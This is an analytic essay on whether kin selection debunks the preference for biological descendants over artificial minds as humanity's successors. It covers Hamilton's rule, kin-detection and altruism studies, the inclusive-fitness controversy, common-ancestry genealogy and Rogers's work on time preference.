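# Evolutionary debunking of the preference for biological descendants as humanity's successors

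## The preference for biological descendants and the argument against it

Many people believe that the rightful heirs of living humans are their biological descendants. A *biological descendant* of a person is someone linked to that person by an unbroken chain of biological reproduction, such as a child or grandchild. A *successor* is any being or population that takes the place living humans now hold in the world. People could easily conflate the two while descendants were the only successors in prospect. Artificial minds are now a second candidate, and some philosophers and technologists think they would be perfectly good successors. An evolutionary argument supports this view. According to this argument, people favour biological descendants because natural selection favoured ancestors who cared for their kin, which would have happened whether or not kin matter more, so the belief is no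 evidence about who ought to come after us.

The choice is between a future in which the world belongs to our biological descendants and one in which it belongs to conscious artificial minds whose lives go at least as well as the descendants' would have. Suppose that the two populations are the same size, and that in both futures everyone alive today lives a full life and decides freely whether to have children.

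These stipulations remove most of the ordinary reasons for dreading the second future. Someone might reject it because computers may feel nothing, or because powerful machines might kill people on the way to it. Those worries are serious, but they concern consciousness and killing rather than ancestry. A person who grants all the stipulations and still thinks the artificial future worse for lack of descent has the *kin-favouring intuition*, the conviction that successors matter more if they descend biologically from us, or matter only if they do.

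### Three convictions about successors

People who say that the future should belong to their descendants may have quite different things in mind.

A parent may think that her own great-grandchildren matter more than other people's. This view ranks humans only against each other, and the ranking depends on who holds it, so two neighbours who both think this way favour different descendants. It gives neither of them a reason to prefer a stranger's remote descendants to an artificial mind.

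Some people hold the wider conviction that human descendants in general matter more than other successors. People without children can hold it as firmly as people with grandchildren. Its opponents tend to attack it in biological terms. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who received the Turing Award in 2025, said "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA" in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Dan Faggella, a market researcher who organises a symposium on AI as a "Worthy Successor", warned his audience against questions that "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". The journalist Sigal Samuel, who was there, reported the remark in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

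Others hold that only biological successors would *continue* humanity. This view concerns what counts as survival and leaves open what other successors would be worth. A family firm that closes has not survived just because a better firm opens in the same building. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli shows how hard it is to settle what survival would mean here. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage leads all our successors to develop heritable traits that make them a new species. They still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. *Homo sapiens* would have gone extinct, yet it seems odd to say that *we* had. Sauchelli quotes two other philosophers on such cases. Toby Ord would count new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity" if we somehow gave rise to them, and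 Hilary Greaves sees no cause for concern in the mere fact that our successors evolve into another species.

Sauchelli says the difficulty is finding a conception of "us" that includes some of our descendants and excludes dangerous AI systems. Defining "us" by ancestry would roughly do this, but defining it by similarity of mind might not, since an artificial mind could in principle be very like ours. One researcher at a major AI company took the idea of continuity further, telling Samuel over drinks after the symposium that the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs because they had learned from human text.

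The debunking argument concerns the wider conviction that human descendants matter more than other successors. Both debunkers and defenders can go wrong by confusing this conviction with related views. A debunker may point out that natural selection easily explains a mother's devotion to her own children, and assume that the same explanation covers concern for the whole species ten thousand years from now. A defender may show that artificial minds would not continue humanity, and assume that they would therefore matter less, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument.

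### Belief, preference and moral truth

Believing that the artificial future would be morally worse is different from merely preferring the human one. Someone with the belief has made a claim that may be true or false, and others can ask her for reasons. Someone with only the preference may be selfish, or may want other things that conflict with it, but she cannot be mistaken about morality because she has made no claim about it. The two are easily confused in conversation because "I would hate to see machines take our place" can express either. The writer Panickssery, for example, states a preference for human descendants without claiming that it reflects a moral truth. The usual kind of debunking argument applies to beliefs, and it is a separate question whether learning the origin of a preference should disturb the person who has it.

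*Partiality* means giving extra weight to some individuals because of their relation to oneself. A father who would save his own child rather than two strangers' children gives his child more than twice the weight of each of the others. Someone who is *impartial* counts equal goods equally, whoever enjoys them, and so has no reason to choose between two equally good futures by ancestry. Partiality can rest on a moral belief rather than a mere preference, since many people think that parents *ought* to put their own children first and would think less of a parent who did not.

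Philosophers disagree about what could make such a belief true. *Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, so cruelty would be wrong even if every human being approved of it. *Antirealists* deny that any moral claims are true in this way. Some of them, the constructivists, accept that there are moral truths but hold that these depend on the attitudes of creatures that value things. A remark in Samuel's Vox article is close to antirealism. She writes that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to themselves. Faggella, by contrast, asks his listeners to take up "the cosmic questions", as though one could compare humans and their replacements from a standpoint that belongs to neither.

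The difference affects how strong the debunking argument is. If moral truth is independent of what anyone feels, natural selection may have shaped human feelings independently of that truth, and the feelings may be badly mistaken. But if moral truth partly consists of those feelings, it is much less clear how they could be mistaken about it.

### How a cause can undermine a belief

A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief lacks justification because of how it was caused. Suppose a father on the jury of a school music competition concludes that his daughter played best, and would have concluded this however she had played. His verdict then gives the rest of the jury no reason to think that she played best. She may still have played best, and if judges who listened from behind a screen also put her first, their verdict supports the belief independently. None of this counts against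 his hope that she wins, because in hoping he makes no judgment about how well she played.

Explanations of this kind can be used against either side. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) offers such an explanation of why some people welcome artificial successors. Kulveit argues that AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, and that ideas presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieve the pain, so cultural evolution can be expected to produce and spread them. Kulveit is mostly describing a mechanism, but if relief from dread is the whole explanation of why someone favours artificial successors, that person's conviction is in the same position as the father's verdict.

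### The argument in numbered form

The argument against the kin-favouring intuition has four premises.

1. Kin selection explains the kin-favouring intuition.
2. Kin selection is an off-track process.
3. If an off-track process explains a belief, the belief is unjustified unless it has independent support.
4. The kin-favouring intuition has no independent support.

Therefore, the intuition is no evidence about which successors matter.

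*Kin selection* is natural selection of a trait through its effects on relatives who are likely to carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which helping relatives spreads even though it reduces the helper's own reproduction. An *off-track process* causes a belief regardless of whether the belief is true, as fatherly pride did in the competition.

A little probability theory makes the conclusion more exact. Let *K* be the claim that biological descendants matter more than other successors, and let *I* be the fact that people find *K* compelling. By Bayes' theorem,

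P(K | I) / P(not-K | I) = [P(K) / P(not-K)] × [P(I | K) / P(I | not-K)].

The last ratio measures how much the intuition should change anyone's confidence in *K*. If kin selection would have produced *I* just as surely had *K* been false, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who gave *K* odds of one to three before considering the intuition should still give it those odds afterwards. So even if the argument succeeds completely, it removes one reason for believing *K*, which may be the only reason many people have, but does not show that *K* is false.

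The ratio is exactly 1 only if off-track causes account for the whole intuition. If kin selection explains a good part of it and careful moral reflection, which is at least somewhat sensitive to the truth, explains the rest, then the ratio is above 1 and the intuition is some evidence. "Explains" in premise 1 therefore has to mean something close to "fully explains", which makes the premise harder to establish than it looks.

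Some critics reject premise 1 on biological grounds. They accept that kin selection shaped care for close relatives but doubt that it explains concern for unborn strangers or a species. Culture, religion or ordinary loyalty to a group may explain that wider concern better. If so, a debunker would have to show that those causes are off-track too.

Philosophers who otherwise agree on little object to premise 2. Some moral realists think that selection and moral truth are connected, for instance because survival and the care of children really are good, so creatures disposed to value them were disposed to get something right. Constructivists also see a connection, because if moral truth depends on what valuing creatures care about, an evolved concern for kin helps determine that truth. Antirealists who think there is no moral truth will say that the premise has nothing to apply to, since no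 belief about successors could track moral truth.

Critics of premise 3 raise an epistemological objection. They think that people are entitled to trust what seems true to them until they have positive grounds for thinking it mistaken, and that explaining where an intuition came from does not by itself provide such grounds. They add that selection probably also influenced the belief that pain is bad. Any rule strict enough to rule out the intuition that favours kin might rule out that belief too, leaving the debunker with no moral premises for recommending any successors, artificial or otherwise.

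Defenders of partiality reject premise 4. They hold that parenthood, ancestry or a shared history gives people real reasons to favour some successors over others, and that these reasons would hold even if everyone first sensed them because of natural selection. This seems the most promising objection, because a critic can make it while accepting all the biology. It also needs the most argument, since a critic who only repeats that descendants matter more is using the intuition to support itself.

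### The public dispute over AI successionism

In 2026 the disagreement became a public quarrel over *AI successionism*, the view that humanity should accept or welcome replacement by artificial minds of sufficient worth. Samuel's article, published in May, describes people who think it wrong even to align AI with human values, and reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium. Samuel opposes them and calls for a new humanism for judging which changes to our species are worth having. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström had already written an essay on the subject in December 2025. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. The following month Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence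 to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). According to the philosopher Émile Torres in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), many readers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and OpenAI's Dean Ball, took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans. It is uncertain how common successionism is. Samuel says that it is not fringe, largely on the evidence of one invitation-only event, whereas *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* attributes "successionist-lite" views to a smaller group among AI builders.

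Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the label "AI successionism" hides half of the problem, and distinguishes *replacement* by AI from the *transformation* of humans into posthumans. On this account, successionists want autonomous superintelligences built from scratch, which would displace humans as an invasive species displaces the animals of an island. Many others in Silicon Valley strongly object to that and want posthumans who are extensions of us, through radical enhancement, merger with machines or the uploading of minds to computers. The technology investor Peter Thiel seems to be in this second group. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds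 and whole bodies.

Torres thinks both programmes lead to the extinction of the biological species. Some advocates of transformation expect ordinary humans to live alongside posthumans, but Torres finds this implausible because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources. This inference is hasty, since it depends on what posthumans would care about, and beings descended from us might keep us for reasons other than usefulness.

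Sorting these cases by ancestry gives a different result from Torres's. A heavily gene-edited child born to human parents is fully a biological descendant, however strange she may be. An uploaded mind is not, even if it remembers a human childhood, because it did not come from biological reproduction. Someone who recoils from both the edited child and the machine built from scratch cannot be relying on descent alone, and neither can someone who welcomes uploads as family while rejecting other artificial minds. A kin-selection account of why descent seems to matter therefore explains at most part of what either person believes.

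## What kin selection and Hamilton's rule explain about care for relatives

Premise 1 of the debunking argument attributes the kin-favouring intuition to kin selection. Biologists developed the theory of kin selection for a narrower purpose, to explain why animals help close living relatives. Care for one's own young was fairly easy to explain, since parents who neglect their young leave fewer surviving offspring. But a bird whose alarm call draws a predator's attention seems to reduce its own chances of reproducing to help its neighbours, so one would expect selection to eliminate such calling. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, worked out when selection would favour it instead.

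### Deriving Hamilton's rule

Suppose a gene makes its carriers help a certain kind of relative. The *cost*, c, is the number of adult offspring the helper forgoes by helping. The *benefit*, b, is the number of extra adult offspring the recipient has as a result. Both are averages, so if helping carries a one-in-ten risk of death for a helper who would otherwise have three more adult offspring, c is 0.3.

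*Relatedness*, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene as the helper. It can be calculated from a family tree. A parent passes a given gene to a given child with probability one half, so each parent-child link between two relatives contributes a factor of ½. If they are connected through two shared ancestors, r is the sum of the values for the two routes.

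| Relative | Routes through the family tree | r | Helping spreads if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | one link: ½ | ½ | 2c |
| Full sibling | two links through each parent: ¼ + ¼ | ½ | 2c |
| Grandchild | two links: ¼ | ¼ | 4c |
| First cousin | four links through each of two grandparents: 1/16 + 1/16 | ⅛ | 8c |

Take first a gene so rare that unrelated individuals practically never have it. Each act of helping removes c offspring of a carrier and adds b offspring of someone who is a carrier with probability r. Only half of a carrier's offspring inherit the gene, but this halves the loss and the gain alike. The number of copies therefore changes by ½(rb − c), and the gene spreads if

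rb > c.

This is *Hamilton's rule*. It also holds for common genes, though the reason is less obvious. Let p be the gene's frequency in the population. A relative may now carry the gene by coincidence as well as by shared descent, so the probability that he has it is r + (1 − r)p. The gene becomes more frequent only if helping adds carriers at a higher rate than the population already contains them. Leaving out the factor of one half, each offspring the helper forgoes would have exceeded the population's rate by 1 − p, and each extra offspring of the recipient exceeds it by r + (1 − r)p − p, which equals r(1 − p). The overall effect on the gene's frequency is proportional to

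br(1 − p) − c(1 − p) = (1 − p)(rb − c).

Since 1 − p is positive until everyone has the gene, the condition is still rb > c. Help given to a random member of the population benefits carriers and non-carriers in their existing proportions, so it does not make the gene more common. This answers the common objection that selection should have made humans equally kind to everyone because they share nearly all their genes.

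Suppose that by nursing a sick relative, a woman would have one fewer child herself but would let the relative raise three more. If the relative is her sister, rb is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so a gene for helping sisters on these terms spreads. If the relative is her cousin, rb is only ⅛ × 3 = 0.375, so a gene for helping cousins on the same terms dies out. Hamilton wrote that if genes strictly determined behaviour, nobody would die to save one other person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

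Debunkers could easily overlook that Hamilton's rule covers all relatives, not just descendants. As the table shows, a brother is as closely related to someone as her own child is, and Hamilton saw nothing special about the parent-offspring relationship except its closeness and "a certain fundamental asymmetry". If people feel more for their descendants than for other equally close relatives, the explanation has to come from b and c, for instance because a small child gains far more from being fed than a grown brother does. Hamilton also thought that animals must have had many more chances to help siblings, cousins and nephews than to help grandchildren or more distant descendants.

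### Inclusive fitness

Hamilton called the quantity that selection tends to increase *inclusive fitness*. It is the number of adult offspring an individual has, minus those it owes to others' help, plus a share of the extra offspring that its own help gives to relatives. Each relative's extra offspring are multiplied by that relative's r. If a woman raises four children, one of whom would have died without her brother's help, and her help lets him raise two more children than he otherwise could, her inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + (½ × 2) = 4. The child her brother saved adds ½ to his inclusive fitness instead.

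Although the woman really does have four children, the subtraction prevents double counting, as Wild and West (2026) explain in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. In some birds and mammals, young adults put off breeding to help their relatives, and later receive help themselves. If we credit these animals with both the help they give and the help they receive, we will overestimate how readily helping evolves. Wild and West add that only departures from the population's average level of help should be subtracted, so the example above assumes a population in which hardly anyone helps.

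### How selection produces care for kin

Hamilton wrote that each organism should *appear* to be attempting to maximise its inclusive fitness. Ancestral mothers knew nothing about genes, so they could not have aimed to spread them. Selection acted on inherited differences in what they felt and did, and favoured feelings that led them to look after their relatives often enough. Hamilton's rule therefore helps to explain why humans have desires such as a mother's wish for her daughter to be well, but it doesn't show that the mother secretly wants to copy her genes.

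Much of the effect of relatedness on how people treat their relatives seems to come through feelings of closeness. *Emotional Closeness as a Mediator of the Effect of Genetic Relatedness* reports that when college students chose which family members they would most likely give life-saving help, closeness was an important immediate cause of their choices. Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, studied how far people travelled to see their relatives. Among distant kin, relatedness made no difference once the researchers accounted for emotional closeness. People travelled further for parents, children and siblings even allowing for closeness, so closeness may not fully explain how people treat their immediate family.

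People cannot see genes, so feelings of this kind can follow relatedness only if something else in their experience indicates who their relatives are. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the mind estimates relatedness from two cues that would have been reliable among hunter-gatherers. One is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, who is then almost certainly a sibling. Younger siblings cannot use this cue for older ones, who were born before them, so the researchers expected them to rely on the second cue, the number of years the two had lived together while growing up.

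They tested the idea with questionnaires completed by more than 600 people. Of these, 154 reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Across the 287 sibling pairs, helping increased with years of living together (a correlation of 0.41) when the participant had not been in a position to see the mother caring for the sibling as a newborn. When the participant had been in that position, the correlation was only 0.05 and the average level of helping was higher. Without that cue, it took about 14 to 18 years of living together to reach the same level of helping. The same pattern appeared when participants rated their disgust at the thought of sex with a sibling, as expected if a single estimate of relatedness governs both helping and sexual aversion.

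This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and they measured the newborn cue indirectly, counting participants as having had it if they had lived with the sibling from birth and were certain they shared a mother. Still, it is hard to think of another reason years spent together would matter so much in one group and so little in the other.

These cues sometimes lead people to treat non-relatives as kin. Participants who had lived longer with an older step-sibling or adoptive sibling were more helpful to that sibling, even though they knew they were not related by blood. The correlation was 0.38, but the sample was only 22 pairs. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* likewise found that living together had more influence than genetic relatedness. The best-known cases involve sexual aversion. In Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up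 in shared peer groups, members of the same group seldom married one another. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* re-examines 14 marriages within such groups and notes that 12 of the couples had been in the same group only after the age of three. The article also discusses Chinese "minor marriages", in which a family adopted a girl to be its son's future wife. Women adopted at older ages tended to have more children.

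Even shared opinions may serve as a cue to kinship. In *Does attitude similarity serve as a heuristic cue for kinship?*, Park and Schaller (2005) reported reaction-time evidence that people associate someone who shares their attitudes with kinship. A mechanism that responds to shared homes and opinions will produce family feeling towards non-relatives.

Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the cues prevail over people's conscious beliefs about who their relatives are. Their figures support this better for sexual aversion than for helping. Among younger siblings, years of living together only marginally predicted helping after the researchers controlled for belief about kinship (a partial correlation of 0.12), whereas belief still predicted helping after they controlled for years together (0.29). Most people's beliefs about their siblings are correct, so the second figure may partly reflect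 actual relatedness. But if belief in kinship can itself increase concern, this matters a good deal to the debunker, because people cannot have watched over or lived with descendants who are not yet born and can only believe that those descendants will be theirs.

### Experiments on helping relatives

Much of the other evidence comes from observing what people do for their families. *Kinship and altruism* (Madsen, Tunney and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier findings that wills in industrial societies tend to divide estates roughly in proportion to relatedness, and that subsistence farmers are twice as likely to cooperate with relatives as with others. These patterns are hard to attribute to relatedness alone, because relatives also tend to live near each other, to have exchanged favours for years and to face disapproval if they refuse to help. Madsen and colleagues wanted an experiment in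 which helping required a real sacrifice.

They chose a skiers' training exercise in which participants sat against a wall as though on a chair, with their thighs and calves at right angles, for as long as they could bear it. The pain rises steeply after about 100 seconds. In the first experiment, 11 men and 13 women from the University of Oxford did this on successive days and earned £0.40 for every 20 seconds. Before each attempt they learned whether the money would go to themselves, to a parent or sibling (r = ½), to a grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew (r = ¼), or to a cousin (r = ⅛). The experimenters randomised the order of recipients and included only relatives of reproductive age who did not live with the participant.

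People held the position longest for themselves, and longer for a parent or sibling than for relatives at r = ¼. They held it no longer for an aunt or nephew than for a cousin. Once differences between individuals were set aside, the recipient's identity accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in times. Further experiments included Zulu participants in South Africa. People in both cultures endured more for closer relatives, though Madsen and colleagues did not find a perfectly linear relationship between endurance and relatedness.

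They describe this as the first unequivocal experimental evidence that kinship affects human altruism, which seems a little strong for the Oxford results. Part of the overall trend comes from people working harder for themselves than for anyone else, which can be explained without Hamilton's rule. The crucial comparison, between relatives with relatedness of ½ and ¼, was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The experimenters could also assign recipients at random, but not families. An Oxford student has usually lived with her sister but not with her aunt, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of relatedness from that of a shared childhood. This is a bigger problem for the view that people can sense relatedness directly than for the theory of kin detection, in which a shared childhood is one of the ways that relatedness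 comes to influence behaviour.

In *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994) asked students in the United States and Japan whom they would help in various imaginary situations, according to the textbook chapter *Understanding Altruism*. When someone's life was at stake and the rescue would be difficult and dangerous, the students were more likely to help close relatives. They also favoured women who had not reached menopause over women who had, as one would expect if reproduction had shaped their choices. For everyday favours, they gave less weight to kinship and preferred to help the sick over the healthy and the poor over the wealthy.

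Madsen and colleagues object that people often say one thing and do another, and that hypothetical rescues involve no real risk. The objection is fair as a point about how people behave. But the contrast between the two kinds of situation is informative even if the students overestimated their courage, because a wish to look good would hardly lead anyone to abandon the older woman. The preference for the sick and the poor also shows that the students considered more than kinship when deciding whom to help, and that kinship mattered more to them as the stakes rose.

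### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Some prominent biologists reject the theory behind these experiments. In *The evolution of eusociality*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) attacked its explanation of sterile workers, the case that had made it famous. These workers are found in ants, bees and other *eusocial* species, in which some members give up reproduction to raise the young of others. Edward O. Wilson had once been among the theory's main proponents.

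Nowak and colleagues object on mathematical grounds that inclusive fitness works only under restrictive assumptions. Selection must be weak, individuals must interact in pairs, and the effects of different actions must simply add up. Many tasks in an insect colony need several workers at once, and together they may achieve far more than the sum of what each could alone. In many models cooperation spreads when some quantity exceeds c/b, but Nowak and colleagues say this quantity is typically not relatedness, and conclude that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". They add that when an inclusive-fitness calculation gives the right answer, ordinary natural selection theory gives the same one.

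Nowak and colleagues also object on biological grounds. They think the decisive factor in the evolution of eusociality was a nest worth defending, and that high relatedness within colonies is a consequence of eusociality rather than its cause. In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so full sisters have a relatedness of ¾. Biologists once thought this explained why so many of these species have sterile workers. But termites and naked mole rats also have sterile workers, even though they don't share this system of inheritance, and some 70,000 species of parasitic wasps and their relatives share it but have no sterile workers.

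Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011) replied in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, which had 137 signatories by the count of Woodford (2019) in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*. They argued that Nowak's group had mistaken the simplifying assumptions of particular models for requirements of the general theory. They pointed out that biologists already knew that the unusual inheritance mattered little, and that the theory explains why eusociality has evolved only in monogamous lineages, where helpers raise full siblings. Their main example was the ratio of males to females among offspring. Inclusive fitness theory has explained up to 96 per cent of the variation in this ratio between species, compared with an average of 5.4 per cent for studies in ecology and evolution generally. This example was picked for its strength and isn't representative, but it counts against the claim that the theory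 adds no insight.

In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015), Liao, Rong and Queller extended Nowak's model and found that relatedness did matter as a cause. Nowak and Allen accused them of distorting the original paper in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015). Queller, Rong and Liao answered in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (2015) that Nowak's side now seemed to accept that relatedness was important. The latest challenge to inclusive fitness comes from Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who want to replace it with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the help an individual receives. Wild and West reply that this counts offspring twice, and that it gives correct predictions only where a second error happens to cancel the first.

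Little of this should worry the debunker. All parties agree that natural selection, working through reproduction, produced care for close relatives. The debunker doesn't need Hamilton's rule to explain care for children, since Hamilton noted that any model that counts adult offspring allows for parental sacrifice. Nowak's group disputes how biologists should calculate the course of selection and whether relatedness started the evolution of sterile workers in insects. Neither point suggests that human family feeling arose because kin really matter more.

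The dispute would matter to a debunker who used exact values of r to predict how strongly people care about different relatives. It would also matter if competition between groups turned out to explain human concern for others better than kinship does, because the debunker would then have to rewrite Premise 1 to refer to the right kind of selection.

### From motive to moral belief

The experiments mostly measured behaviour or willingness to act. A student who endures pain for half a minute longer for her brother than for her cousin shows that she is more willing to suffer for him. Nobody asked her whether her brother's welfare matters more than her cousin's, and she might well say that it doesn't. Burnstein's students reported whom they *would* rescue, not whom they ought to rescue. Madsen and colleagues themselves treat kinship as a baseline against which people weigh other considerations,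 including obligation and "a moral sense". The debunking argument requires an explanation of a moral belief, and even a very strong motive can fail to produce one, as when people who badly want to cheat on their taxes still don't conclude that cheating is right.

Research on incest provides the best evidence that kin cues can affect moral judgment. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides studied how people's upbringing affects their moral opposition to incest in *Does morality have a biological basis?* (2003). In the later study, Lieberman and colleagues asked 186 people to rank 19 acts by how wrong they were, including consensual sex between a brother and sister they did not know. Among participants with one sibling of the opposite sex and no newborn cue, those who had lived with that sibling for longer ranked sibling incest as more wrong (a correlation of 0.38 in 47 people). Years spent with a sibling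 of the same sex made no difference, and living together did not make people harsher about unrelated acts such as robbery or assault, so it is hard to attribute the result to a strict or traditional home.

So a cue that evolved to guide people's own conduct can also influence how they judge the conduct of others. However, the samples were small, and the apparent difference between people with and without the newborn cue was not statistically significant in this part of the study. More importantly, disgust at incest may spread to moral judgment more readily than affection does. Someone who finds an act revolting can easily come to think that nobody should do it. But loving her own brother does not obviously lead her to think that brothers matter more than other people, let alone that everyone should favour her brother. To explain the kin-favouring intuition in the same way, a debunker would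 need evidence that attachment to their own relatives leads people to believe that human descendants matter more than other successors, even when the descendants are somebody else's.

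## Whether kin selection explains concern for distant descendants and the human species

In nearly all the evidence for kin selection, the helper and the relative are alive at the same time and usually know each other. But the kin-favouring intuition concerns people who may live thousands of years from now, most of whom will descend from strangers. To explain the intuition, a debunker has to show that kin selection could produce concern for such people, and the arithmetic of relatedness makes this difficult.

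### Relatedness over many generations

Relatedness halves with each generation, so a person's relatedness to a single descendant n generations later is (½)ⁿ. It is ⅛ for a great-grandchild and 1/1,024 after ten generations. By Hamilton's rule, a gene that led someone to have one fewer child in order to help a tenth-generation descendant would spread only if the help let that descendant raise more than 1,024 extra children.

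However, a person's total relatedness to their descendants need not shrink from one generation to the next. If everyone has two children, a person has 2ⁿ descendants in the nth generation, and their relatedness adds up to 2ⁿ × (½)ⁿ = 1 in every generation. Together, a woman's 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation are as large a genetic stake as her two children. A debunker might infer that selection could have made people care about their distant descendants, provided they cared about them as a group.

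Kin selection could favour concern for distant descendants only if our ancestors had ways of helping their own remote descendants more than other people's, and it is hard to think of any. A forager who dug a well might have benefited people three centuries later, but they would have been whoever lived nearby. If each person has two children, a woman in a well-mixed tribe of 4,000 has 2¹², or 4,096, lines of descent after twelve generations, about as many as the tribe has members. A few generations later, nearly everyone descends from both her and her neighbours. A gene that made her dig the well would then help carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers, so it would not spread.

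Many of these descendants would also carry none of her DNA. The figure of (½)ⁿ is an average, and parents pass on DNA in long blocks rather than gene by gene. When an egg or sperm forms, the parent's paired chromosomes exchange segments at only about 33 places. The number of separate blocks in someone's ancestry therefore grows by about 33 a generation on each parent's side, while the number of ancestors doubles. Ten generations back, the DNA that a person received from one parent consists of about 320 blocks, but the family tree has 512 places for ancestors on that side. More than half of those ancestors supplied none of the person's DNA. The anthropologist John Hawks notes in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?* that even fifth cousins sometimes share no DNA from their common ancestors. Within a few centuries, then, a person can have descendants who carry none of her DNA, and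 the kin-favouring intuition still applies to them.

Family trees also merge across the whole species. The number of lines in a person's ancestry doubles with each generation back and soon exceeds the number of people alive at the time. The statistician Joseph Chang proved in 1999 that in a large, randomly mating population of N people, the most recent person from whom everyone descends probably lived about log₂N generations ago. For a million people, that is about 20 generations.

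In *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004) assumed that most people find partners within their own group or region, since people do not choose partners at random from the whole world. According to Hawks, their models put the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive today between 3,000 and 4,000 years ago, or 70 to 100 generations. Olson explains in *Research on Ancestry* that the date is so recent because occasional links between clusters of people make the whole network behave much like a single cluster. The dates come from simulations, and Rohde, Olson and Chang acknowledged that real migration rates are not well known. Hawks thinks their assumptions were probably conservative, which would make the true date even more recent.

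The same mathematics applies to the future. The website Humphrys genealogy describes a second result of Chang's, that far enough back every person is an ancestor either of everyone alive today or of nobody alive today. In the random-mating model, reaching that point takes about 1.77 times as many generations as reaching the most recent common ancestor. For a stable population of eight billion, it would take some 58 generations, or less than two thousand years, and longer in a world with real barriers between populations. Anyone alive today whose line survives that long will be an ancestor of every human then living. Wanting the distant future to belong to one's own descendants therefore amounts to wanting it to belong to humans.

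Someone who thinks about genealogy might extend family feeling to the whole species, but natural selection could not have produced concern for the species in this way. Once everyone descends from the same woman to much the same degree, helping any of them no longer favours her genes over anybody else's.

### Rogers on time preference

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, tried to calculate how much natural selection would lead people to value benefits that arrive after a generation or more. *Time preference* is how much more someone values a benefit now than the same benefit later. Rogers assumed that selection has had enough time to settle human preferences, so that people are indifferent between two options that spread their genes equally well.

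Suppose a mother can either use some food now or save it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds when she reaches the age her mother is now. Two women of the same age can expect the same number of future children, so an equal improvement in survival is worth equally much in either case. The difference is that the mother's relatedness to herself is 1 and her relatedness to her daughter is ½. Saving therefore breaks even when the daughter gains exactly twice what the mother gives up. If savings grow at a yearly rate i over a generation of T years, this requires

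e^(iT) = 2, so i = ln 2 / T.

In a growing population, one must add the growth rate, because each later birth is a smaller fraction of the whole. Rogers took long-run growth in prehistory to be about zero. With a generation length of 28.9 years, a figure from Taiwan in 1906, i is 0.693/28.9, or about 2.4 per cent a year. Rogers then allowed for uncertainty about which relative would receive the benefit, and found that people of all ages should discount benefits more than fifty years away at roughly 2 per cent a year.

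Three hundred years is a little over ten of these generations. Over that time, a benefit discounted at 2.4 per cent a year keeps about 1/1,300 of its value, and one discounted at 2 per cent keeps about 1/400. On these figures, someone would hardly give up a meal to save a descendant's life in the 2320s. This calculation is for a benefit to one descendant, so it is consistent with the constant total above. If the benefit multiplied along with the descendants and reached all of them, the doubling of their number would cancel the halving of relatedness.

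The economists Robson and Szentes (2008) showed that the calculation does not work as it stands. Their comment, which has the same title as Rogers's paper, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, makes two main objections. One is to Rogers's use of the number of future children expected at each age to measure a person's prospects of reproducing. This measure gives everyone of the same age the same prospects, but a daughter whose mother saved for her has better prospects than one whose mother did not. In an example that Robson and Szentes worked out in full, parents who followed Rogers's formula would save too little for their children.

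Their other objection is that mothers may never make the transfer on which Rogers based the interest rate. A mother of 20 could save for her newborn daughter to use at 20, and a mother of 30 could save for hers to use at 30. To be just worthwhile, the first transfer would have to double in value over 20 years and the second over 30, so no single interest rate could make both just worthwhile. In the worked example, parents help their young children directly and save nothing for them to use at the parents' present age. Other kinds of saving then determine the interest rate, and the figure of 2 per cent does not follow. In a later paper, *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2009), Robson and Samuelson tie the discount rate to population growth and mortality, and find that it is higher when whole populations face the same risks.

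Robson and Szentes still give the relatedness of one half an important role, and the halving at each generation does not depend on any theory of interest. The debunker loses a precise prediction, but even a rough one fits the intuition badly. Someone who thinks that human descendants matter more than artificial minds usually believes this about the year 10,000 as much as about the next century. If kin selection had shaped this conviction directly, one would expect it to weaken rapidly with distance and to favour the believer's own line.

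### Why sharing genes does not make humanity one family

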